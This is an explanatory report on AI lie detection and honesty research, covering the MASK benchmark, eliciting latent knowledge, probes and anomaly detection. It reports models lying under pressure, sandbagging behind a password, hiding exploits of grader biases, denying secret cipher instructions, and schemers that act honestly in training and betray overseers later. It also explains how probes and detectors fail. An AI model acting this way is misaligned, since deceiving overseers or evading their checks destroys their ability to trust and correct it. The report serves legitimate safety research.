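# Lie detection in AI honesty research, from Truthful AI and eliciting latent knowledge to 2026

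## Truthfulness, honesty and lies: the Truthful AI proposal of 2021

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. To make a chat assistant, they add a second stage in which people, or other models standing in for people, rate the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network towards the kind of answer that gets high ratings. Neither stage rewards truth as such. Prediction rewards text that resembles what people write, including their misconceptions. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of asking what happens if you break a mirror. A weak model answers that the mirror is broken, and a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The rating stage rewards whatever looks right to the rater. *AI alignment research links* points out that answering as a human judge would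 is the same task as answering truthfully only while the judge understands what is going on. A model that has learned to answer as the judge would could therefore pass many tests of truthfulness.

A model may state a falsehood because it absorbed the error from its training text. It may also hold the right answer, in whatever sense a network holds answers, but give a wrong one because training rewards the wrong one more. Lie detection is about the second case. In this report, a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. A lie detector is a procedure that scores a model's statement for whether it is a lie.

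Some detectors use only the text of the statement, or the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Others ask the model follow-up questions and check its answers for signs of lying. A third group uses the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Researchers label a set of statements as honest or lying, record the activations *a* for each one, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·a + b* is high for the lies and low for the honest statements. They then flag any new statement whose score exceeds a threshold.

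A detector's true positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest statements it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a statement raises both. When lies are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged statements are honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the lies and 495 of the 9,900 honest statements, so fewer than one in six flagged statements is a lie.

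### Truthful, honest, undeluded

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which discusses lie detectors only briefly. Evans and colleagues considered what standards society should set for the statements of AI systems, and they worried about the scale at which these systems could deceive people. A system that says whatever is most likely to close a sale could tell a different falsehood to each of millions of people, and tell the truth only to the few customers who know enough to notice a lie.

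They define three properties, each covering every statement S:

- **Truthful:** ∀S (states(S) ⇒ true(S)). If the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)). If the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ true(S)). If the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. Because it is honest, it believes what it states, and because it is undeluded, what it believes is true. Neither property is enough alone, which Evans and colleagues illustrate with the statement "It's a bird", said of something in the sky.

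| In the sky | What the system believes | The statement "It's a bird" | A perfect lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird | A bird | True and honest | No flag |
| A plane | A bird | False but honest | No flag |
| A plane | A plane | False and dishonest | Flag |
| A bird | A plane | True but dishonest | Flag |

The system that mistakes a plane for a bird matters more for lie detection than the one that says "bird", believes "plane" and happens to be right. The first system's statement is false, but even a perfect lie detector would pass it, because the system believes what it says. The second case is the reason Evans and colleagues write only that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed" to be honest. A dishonest system could be fully truthful only if its beliefs were wrong every time it said something it disbelieved.

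The table leaves out a system with no view about the object. If such a system says "It's a bird", it breaks the rule for honesty because it does not believe what it states, but it has not lied. Much of what people call hallucination may be like this, and a detector that looks for disbelief would not catch it. A system that makes no statements and has no beliefs trivially satisfies all three definitions. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans defines honesty more strictly, as accurately reporting what the system believes.

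### The case against requiring honesty alone

Evans and colleagues reject relying only on checking statements against a system's beliefs and trusting those beliefs to improve as systems become more capable. Some of their reasons are stronger than others.

One is that nobody can say with confidence what an AI system believes. In 2021 it was unclear whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, believed anything. Truthful AI takes no firm position on how to ascribe beliefs, but suggests that a good method would predict the system's behaviour wherever the system acts competently, and would correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. These conditions are sensible but hard to meet. The difficulty is smallest for plain facts, where one can ask the question in several ways and compare the answers.

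A developer who wants a system that can lie with impunity could make it so opaque that the word "belief" hardly applies to it. Training could also produce such a system without anyone intending it, if lying earned more reward and opacity helped the system get past honesty checks. Regulators could respond by certifying only the kinds of system whose honesty they can check, but *Truthful AI* warns that this might narrow the range of permissible models and drive developers away from the scheme. These problems weaken the case for an honesty rule that covers every company, including dishonest ones. They matter much less when a laboratory wants to know whether its own model is lying to it, because the laboratory has no wish to evade its own check.

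The third problem raised in the paper is that some systems have no clear speaker. Suppose a company's spokesperson tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false. We might well say that the company lied, even though she did not. A large network of AI components could similarly produce falsehoods without any single component contradicting its own beliefs, and a lie detector attached to the component that speaks would not detect them. A truthfulness standard handles this case more easily, because it can hold the company responsible if the system as a whole could have avoided the falsehood.

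One objection is what Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. A developer could also induce the belief on purpose, and perhaps switch it on only for conversations with customers.

A false belief can impair the system that holds it. A system that believes its product is flawless, for example, will also reason badly about repairs and refunds. "Truthful AI" answers that a developer could deploy the system where the delusion misleads users badly but hardly hinders the system. If the "belief" shows up only in sales talk, however, and everything else the system does tracks the truth, then by the paper's own conditions for ascribing beliefs it is doubtful that the system believes the sales talk, and a good enough detector ought to flag it as a lie. Delusion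 therefore defeats a perfect lie detector only where the false belief also runs through the system's competent behaviour. This narrows the loophole but doesn't close it, because many profitable falsehoods concern matters on which a system never has to act.

### Negligent falsehoods and who would judge them

Evans and colleagues' "best guess" is that enforcing honesty alone would be insufficient, but that honesty certification could still be part of a wider scheme. Their main proposed standard is that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The system's reasons for making the statement are irrelevant. The definition refers to likelihood because the people enforcing a standard do not know for certain what is false. The feasibility condition protects a system that had only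 misleading information, or that spoke on something beyond the ability of any contemporary AI.

Evaluators judge a statement in two steps. First they estimate how likely it is to be false, using everything known, including evidence that emerged after it was made. Then they ask whether the system could have known better, for instance by comparing it with similar systems in the same position. Suppose an AI hat seller claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim was negligent if nearly every other system in that trade would have been more accurate or said "I don't know". Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would hear complaints afterwards. The paper leaves open whether the evaluators should be expert panels, decentralised groups modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, or AI systems working with people.

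A truthfulness standard requires someone to decide what is true, and *Truthful AI* itself mentions Orwell's Ministry of Truth. It warns that a political faction could appoint friendly judges, and that their rulings could outlast the faction, either as precedent or through AI judges that the same body had earlier certified as truthful. It proposes letting AI systems voice almost any opinion with suitable caveats, basing rulings on evidence rather than precedent, and perhaps having several evaluating bodies, though it concedes that this would also create more bodies to capture. The honesty check, which the paper gives a lesser role, has an advantage here, because comparing a statement with the speaker's belief doesn't require anyone to rule on whether the belief is correct.

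### The lie detector in the paper, and two meanings of "lie"

A truthfulness standard also needs evaluators who understand a topic at least as well as the systems they judge. If a system knows more than they do, they can penalise claims that they cannot verify and lose the benefit of its knowledge, or accept the claims and leave it free to lie. Evans and colleagues write that being unable to tell truthful systems from deceptive ones would be "cause for extreme concern". (The problem of supervising systems that know more than people do acquired a literature of its own within months.)

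Truthful AI suggests "some analogue of a lie detector test" to fill this gap, in two short paragraphs of its section on robustness. People can sometimes tell from body language that someone is lying, and a brain scan might one day do better. For some AI systems, a comparable process might find mismatches between what the system states and what it believes. Developers could use it to search for situations in which a model becomes dishonest, and train the model on those. It might also help with claims too sophisticated for people to check. The paper also warns that if a system becomes deluded in unfamiliar conditions, it could say many false things that it believes, and the detector would reveal no problem.

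More generally, *Truthful AI* expresses hope for transparency tools, which are methods for understanding the mechanisms behind a system's behaviour. Without them, developers know only how they trained a system and how it behaved on the inputs they tried, so they could easily miss a system that lies only on a rare trigger. The appendix connects this to a graver danger, the "treacherous turn", in which a system with its own aims cooperates until its overseers can no longer stop it. Overseers could ask the system whether it would ever knowingly do something they would disapprove of. But to train it to answer truthfully, people may first need to be able to check the answer themselves by looking inside the system. This part of the plan therefore needs a lie detector.

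The paper, however, defines a "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. A footnote makes this more exact by imagining many slightly different worlds. The statement is a lie if, across them, it varies with what would benefit the speaker and hardly at all with the facts. This definition does not require the speaker to disbelieve the statement, which is what lie detectors look for, so "optimised falsehood" is a better name. If training on sales figures has led the hat seller to believe what it says about its hats, its claim is an optimised falsehood, but no lie detector should flag it. Conversely, a model may get a geography quiz wrong because a user told it to. It disbelieves every answer it gives, so a detector should flag them all, even though the model has no evident benefit to gain.

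### MASK: scoring honesty apart from accuracy

In January 2022 the post *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* took up the paper's main target and proposed building language models that are truthful and still competitive with the best of their day. A large test of honesty came later, with *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It argued that many supposed tests of honesty measured how much a model knows, so that better-informed models looked more honest. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures honesty separately from knowledge.

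Each of the 1,500 examples in the MASK benchmark concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written pressure prompt puts the model in a situation, such as drafting a press statement, where saying something false would serve another goal. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. A second model identifies the answer given under pressure, S. If S differs from B, the response counts as a lie. Comparing B with the known answer measures accuracy. The formal definition of lying also requires an intent to mislead, which Ren and colleagues built into the scenarios but did not test for.

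The researchers tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty correlated negatively with it (−59.9%). To check their labels, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier responses had been lies; its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. They also tried two ways to make small Llama 2 models more honest. Adjusting internal activations towards those of a model prompted to be honest improved honesty by 6.6% and 13.1%, depending on the model. A one-line instruction to be honest did about as well, with improvements of 12.2% and 8.8%.

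The correlation between scale and dishonesty should be treated with some caution. The honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so evasive answers and missing beliefs both count in a model's favour. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, which is evidence that belief can be measured, but it also means that fewer of their responses were exempt from counting as lies because the model lacked a belief. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reply on the authors' behalf said that they had also computed a version of the score without the no-belief cases, and called the two metrics equally valid.

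Scores have since risen considerably for some models. By September 2025, the public leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), listed Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning at 95.33, compared with 72.27 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes Anthropic's own figures, gives 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI set itself a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK and, within a week or so, released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. It is hard to tell how scores now change with scale because, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, only a few of the newer frontier models came with a MASK result. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25–35% of responses, so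 a high score can partly reflect reticence.

A model that sincerely states false beliefs does well on MASK's honesty score, as the 2021 definitions require, but poorly on its accuracy score, which the researchers could calculate because they chose propositions whose answers they knew. They also treat the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief. That seems reasonable for a model that yields to a prompt but otherwise says what it believes. However, a model with a lasting reason to deceive could give the same false answer to the neutral question, and MASK would score it as honest.

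## Eliciting latent knowledge and the answers humans cannot check, from 2021

MASK relies on questions with known answers. A model that knows more than its overseers is a harder case, because nobody can label its answers true or false. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that works mostly on the theory of making advanced AI safe. Researchers call the problem ELK, after the title.

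### The vault and the reporter

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI operates the machinery. Its main component is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge how good samples of predicted footage look, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences, and the AI carries out the one whose predicted footage scores best.

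Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a picture of an undisturbed room, and the footage would look as good as if the thief had really been stopped. This can happen without any part of the system aiming to deceive anyone, because the search selects for good footage and faked footage can be very good. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable system might get round any number of them, and Christiano and colleagues think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

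"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts instead from the fact that the predictor must take the tampering into account to predict what the camera will show once it no longer shows the room. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, although nothing in the predicted footage reveals it. The proposal therefore adds a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's computation of what is going on to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A reliable "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

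People can train the reporter only on answers they are sure of. The obvious strategy is to train it while a weak AI runs the vault, because people can follow everything a weak AI does and spot its clumsy attempts at tampering. The reporter might then still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to work out what is happening anyway, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

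### Two reporters with the same loss

Two different reporters can do equally well in training. A direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which human category covers it. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the actions, and infers what a person who saw them would believe.

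In this invented example, the question is always "Is the diamond in the vault?" The training set consists of 1,000 cases like those in the first three rows. The last row is a case from after training.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
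| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| The diamond leaves while the camera receives a flawless forgery | The diamond | Yes (wrongly) | No | Yes |

Suppose the loss, which training tries to reduce, is the share of answers that differ from the human labels. Both reporters have a loss of 0 on the 1,000 training cases. The reporters disagree only about the flawless forgery. People can't add correctly labeled examples of such forgeries to the training set, because they would mistakenly label them "yes".

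Labelling mistakes give the human simulator a lower training loss than the direct translator. The translator's loss is the share of training cases in which the human label differs from the answer that the predictor's knowledge supports. A perfect human simulator always outputs the human label, so its loss is 0 even when the label is wrong. If the labellers miss one theft in the 1,000 cases, the translator gives the right answer and has a loss of 0.001, while the simulator copies the mistake and has a loss of 0. More careful labelling can at best make the two losses equal. Christiano and colleagues set labelling mistakes aside for most of their report because they already find equal losses worrying enough.

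When both reporters fit the training labels equally well, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. If the predictor stores the diamond's location in some simple form, the location is easy to read off, and training may well find the direct translator. If the predictor's concepts have little to do with ours, translation could require a lot of computation, and simulating a human might take less. Much of the disagreement over how serious a problem ELK is comes down to which reporter is easier to find.

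### Builder, breaker and the worst case

Christiano and colleagues look for a better strategy by playing a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can object that the situation is inconsistent or that training would still find the good reporter. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose something else. To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

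Suppose the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws, while an observer thinks of a few others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the case wrong. The breaker then proposes a reporter that reasons in human concepts but more thoroughly than the observer, checking all hundred flaws. This reporter makes a mistake only when the predictor itself missed the trick, and the direct translator makes the same mistake in those cases, so the labels again don't distinguish the two. The breaker's reporter would still overlook an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

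The builder could next use AI assistants to teach people about transistors. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than producing an explanation that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. They want a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed for training, and the assistants could use up that small addition before people had learned enough.

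The standard is strict, since one plausible counterexample defeats a strategy. The breaker may assume, for instance, that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables and the probabilities linking them, although no real neural network is so neat. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard because a method that works for human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, when there is little time to find another. Working through simplified cases on paper is also quicker than waiting for experiments. These are good reasons to look for guarantees, but a counterexample of this sort shows only that a strategy is not guaranteed to work. It is weak evidence about whether a particular probe will work on a particular model today.

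In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role and submit proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that the proposal dealt with all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, not that ARC thought the problem was solved. ARC also published new counterexamples for the main families of proposals.

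One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary. Suppose two situations produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in the first and a thief has hacked the camera in the second. The human simulator has to answer "yes" in both, because it uses only what a person could see, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. A bonus for answers that are hard to predict, or that change with the predictor's internal state, therefore seems to favour the translator.

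The counterexample is a reporter that estimates how likely a human would consider each explanation of the footage, then picks one at random, using the predictor's internal state as the source of randomness. If a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at 10%, this reporter answers "no" in about one such case in ten. Its answers change with the internal state but carry no information about whether the diamond is there. It still gets a perfect training score, because when a human is certain, there is only one answer to pick. ARC had listed this counterexample beforehand, so it gave the best proposals of this kind honourable mentions.

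Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers seem useless for that, but a reporter could hide helpful information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions humans have no opinion about. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to versions that blocked these simple ways of hiding information, and then described subtler ways.

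### What a perfect lie detector would reveal

Unlike lie detection, ELK is not about whether the AI is "lying". Christiano and colleagues stress that their questions are instead about plain facts in the outside world, such as where the diamond is. The SmartVault's predictor outputs only footage, so a lie detector has no statement to score until someone adds a reporter.

For a model that can speak, however, a perfect solution to either problem would solve the other. Suppose a detector flags a statement exactly when the model making it believes it to be false. Overseers can have the model assert S and then not-S. If the detector flags only not-S, the model believes S. If it flags only S, the model believes not-S, and if it flags neither, the model has no view. The overseers learn what the model believes without knowing anything about S. This works even though they told the model what to assert,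 because a lie in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Conversely, if a model states S and its overseers have a working reporter for it, they can ask the reporter whether S is true. If the reporter, drawing on what the model knows, answers "no", the statement was a lie.

Real detectors are unlikely to be perfect in the required way. A probe may respond to something involved in the act of lying, such as a decision to mislead the user or the effort of keeping a story consistent. Neither need be present when a model recites S and then not-S on request, so the probe could give both sentences the same low score. Such a probe can't be used to read off the model's beliefs, but it might still catch spontaneous lies. It might even catch lies about matters beyond human knowledge, if the model produces them in the same way as lies that people can check.

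It also might not catch the failure that worried ARC. The human simulator's false answer counts as a lie because the predictor it is attached to has the information to give a true one. But the system just computes what a human would believe and outputs that, without anything like a decision to conceal the truth.

A probe trained to recognise falsehood has the equal-loss problem. Researchers can train it only on statements whose truth they know. On all of these, "false according to the model" and "false according to humans" coincide, so a probe that tracks human belief gets the same training score as one that tracks the model's belief. If a model says the diamond is safe after a theft that humans can't detect, the probe that tracks human belief would not flag the statement. High accuracy on more human-checked statements can't rule out this failure, however many are tested.

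### Burns's search for the model's own beliefs

Collin Burns argued in December 2022 that this problem might be easier than it looks. He had led work on contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth in a network's activations without labels marking which answers are correct. The method records a model's activations for pairs of opposite answers to the same question. It then fits a probe so that the two scores in each pair add up to about 1, like the probabilities of a statement and its negation, and are not both near one half.

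Burns's argument about superhuman models assumes that few features of a network obey the rules of logic as truth does. The sentiment and grammar of a passage, for example, do not. Perhaps only two or three features do, such as what the model believes, what a human would say and what a misaligned AI would say. If a search could list them all, overseers would need only a little more information to identify the model's belief. They could, for example, use questions that no human can answer. On those questions, the feature for what a human would say should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should give a confident answer.

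A critic on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appears, replied that language models are very good at playing roles. A superhuman model might represent what a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist would believe, what a superhuman liberal would believe, and the beliefs of hundreds of other characters who disagree in complicated ways. Burns's test with hard questions would eliminate ordinary human opinion but not the views of these characters, because a superhuman partisan can be as confident as the model itself. Burns had partly anticipated larger numbers of candidates and thought that even 1,024, which ten yes-or-no choices could narrow to one, might be manageable. That would require overseers to have a test for making each choice, and nobody has shown one for candidates of this kind.

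The method now looks more like an important first attempt than a usable tool. Its accuracy averaged about 71%, roughly four percentage points better than simply asking the model. A later review credited Burns with opening up the subject but concluded that the plain version of the method was not a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge. Burns had cautioned that the experiments did not show that the method could recover superhuman knowledge or catch a model that was actively deceiving people.

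### Asking whether the reasons are the usual ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes an approach that does not require finding a feature for truth. It starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. Researchers would look for an explanation, in terms of the network's weights, of why the network predicts a steady image of a diamond in these cases. For a predictor that models physics in detail, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the network predicts the same image in a new case, researchers would check whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction.

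Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but now because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation no longer holds, so the method should flag the case. In the general version, *f* is some feature of the network's output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and E[*f*] is its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x\**, the method estimates how much of the difference *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary in the trusted cases. This doesn't require people to label thefts they cannot see.

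The Alignment Research Center hoped that the method would also expose deliberate deception. A model might answer truthfully during training because it calculates that this will help it survive, then start to lie once it is in use. Its answers would depend on its beliefs about the world during training, but later on what it would be useful for people to think. If the method could tell these two mechanisms apart, it would flag the lies without anyone having to collect examples of lying.

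David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to doubt this. In posts of May 2025 he pointed out that a scheming model might betray its overseers for the same reason it had earlier behaved well, namely that this was the most useful thing to do at the time. Harmless novelty causes the opposite problem. If a thief attacks with nanobots and the AI defends the diamond with nanobots, the diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. A strict definition of "usual" would produce constant false alarms, and a loose one would miss the betrayal. This seems the most serious objection to the method as a lie detector, and ARC had no agreed answer to it when he left.

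Finding the explanations is also a problem. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, observes that when a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", there is nothing more to explain within the network, which has just learned a fact about its training text. But if researchers also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, they dismiss the behavior they were worried about without explaining it. He saw no principled way to decide which facts need explaining, and no way to stop an automated search from wasting time on explanations that the model doesn't have. For example, a model might have learned separate facts about apples and the Moon without learning the theory of gravity that explains both.

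In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that it now aims to explain everything a network computes and to accept only facts about its input data without explanation. This draws a much clearer line between what needs explaining and what doesn't, but it makes the task more ambitious. The commenter conceded that separating what a network has learned about its data from what it computes still takes real work.

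Anomaly detection is now "mostly on the back burner" at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which ARC researcher Mike Winer gives his own view. He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. ARC concentrates instead on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without running it on samples. It has an algorithm that does this for simple networks with random weights, more efficiently than running them on random inputs and averaging. The long-term aim is to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic, including in cases too rare to appear in any test. But trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of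 how to use that structure.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 to advance this programme. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) presents it as a backup in case existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he gives a 20–30% chance that they will. The programme depends on two claims. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

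## Testing detectors on models that lie, 2025 to 2026

The early lie detectors did well on models that researchers had told to lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan, Evans and colleagues, 2023) followed each suspect statement with a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions and trained a simple classifier on the answers. In early 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported probes that caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%.

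Later studies mostly use two other measures, AUROC and balanced accuracy. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, and the result does not depend on the detector's threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest statements that it passes at a given threshold. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% therefore scores (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. A detector with a good AUROC can still have a balanced accuracy near 0.5 if its threshold is badly placed.

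### Anthropic's search for a truth serum

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) wanted a "truth serum" for AI, a technique that makes a model say only what it believes. Developers could deploy the honest version of the model, or just use it to question the original about its goals. They could also use it as a lie detector by asking it to identify the original's lies.

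The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, ruled out any supervision specific to the test. A technique could learn from generic true and false statements, but not from labelled examples of the lies it would have to catch. The researchers knew the right answers, which they needed to score the results, but the rule mimics the cases where honesty matters most, when a model has superhuman knowledge or private knowledge of its own plans. It tests whether a technique developed on questions people can check also works on questions they can't check.

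In one of the five settings, Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a cipher that shifts each letter by 19 places, and to deny knowing about them. When a user asks what "mkxtm xtva fhfxgm ebdx abza wktft" means, the model replies that it isn't aware of any secret constraint. The line decodes to "treat each moment like high drama", and the model can follow such instructions when it answers other questions. Someone who can't read the cipher has no way to check the denial, so a detector that tracked that person's beliefs, like ELK's human simulator, would not reliably catch the lie.

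Two other settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. It gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user announced a harmful purpose, and it lied under pressure in MASK. For the remaining two, researchers trained one model to do its best at mathematics only when given a password, and another to hide that it exploits supposed biases in the models that grade it, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

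On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning them on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the test questions, so the improvement is evidence that the models already knew the answers.

Detection improved less. Asking a model whether a transcript of its own answers contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method, asking an honesty-tuned version of the model, gave 0.88. Probes did worse. A probe built with Apollo's recipe had reached 0.964 on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but one built with a close copy of the recipe reached only 0.696 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reading just the last token of each response raised the best result to 0.816. After poor results on MASK and on the model with the hidden habit, Wang and colleagues stopped working on probes.

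The success of simply asking is only partly reassuring, because three of the models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies when someone quoted them back in another conversation. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that coherent deception may not arise easily by default, though they made little effort to build a model that would lie coherently. They were also unsure of some labels. Without its password, the mathematics model reported errors in 77% of its wrong solutions, but also in 40% of its correct ones.

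### Deception without reliable examples

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, discuss detectors of strategic deception, which means systematically causing false beliefs in others to reach a goal. They argue that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which are needed to score such detectors.

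Some apparent deception may be a reflex, like a stick insect's camouflage, rather than an attempt to influence what someone believes, like a poker player's bluff. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting by reflex. Researchers can investigate this by changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes to match, but each example takes careful work.

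A model that says something false may also be role-playing. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt that cast it as a Secret Service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini denied the breach, but in the style of a novel, with lines such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". When asked who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would count the denial as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

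Prompts can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, its claim was honest, and a detector that didn't flag it would be right even if the test counted this as a missed lie.

One remedy is to look for any lie, whatever the model's intentions, because lies are easier to produce than strategic deception. Researchers must still establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a statement made while playing a role is a lie. Another remedy is to use the model's written reasoning to label its responses as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but it labels a deceptive response as honest whenever the written reasoning doesn't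 mention the deception.

Researchers can also build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a fault so that they can test methods on it. But fine-tuning can change what a model does without changing what it believes. Studying AI agents at work seems more promising to Smith and colleagues, because an agent's actions can contradict its words, but everyday behaviour has more possible innocent explanations. Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but nobody could show this without examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't regard any of these difficulties as insurmountable. Their argument is most damaging to claims about strategic deception, because a test of lie detection requires proof only of what the model believes, not of what it intends.

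### The weak hope and the strong hope

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute set out to supply that proof. They first examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Even before modification, Llama 3.3 70B, the most common starting point for such models, falsely "confessed" to hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

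Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several. Moderate accuracy is enough, and it doesn't matter much if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying, since auditors can follow up its warnings with other methods. Under the strong hope, a detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as that it has no hidden goal, even if the model is lying. A developer could then base part of a safety argument on the result. Most earlier work implicitly aimed at the strong hope, and the study focuses on it too.

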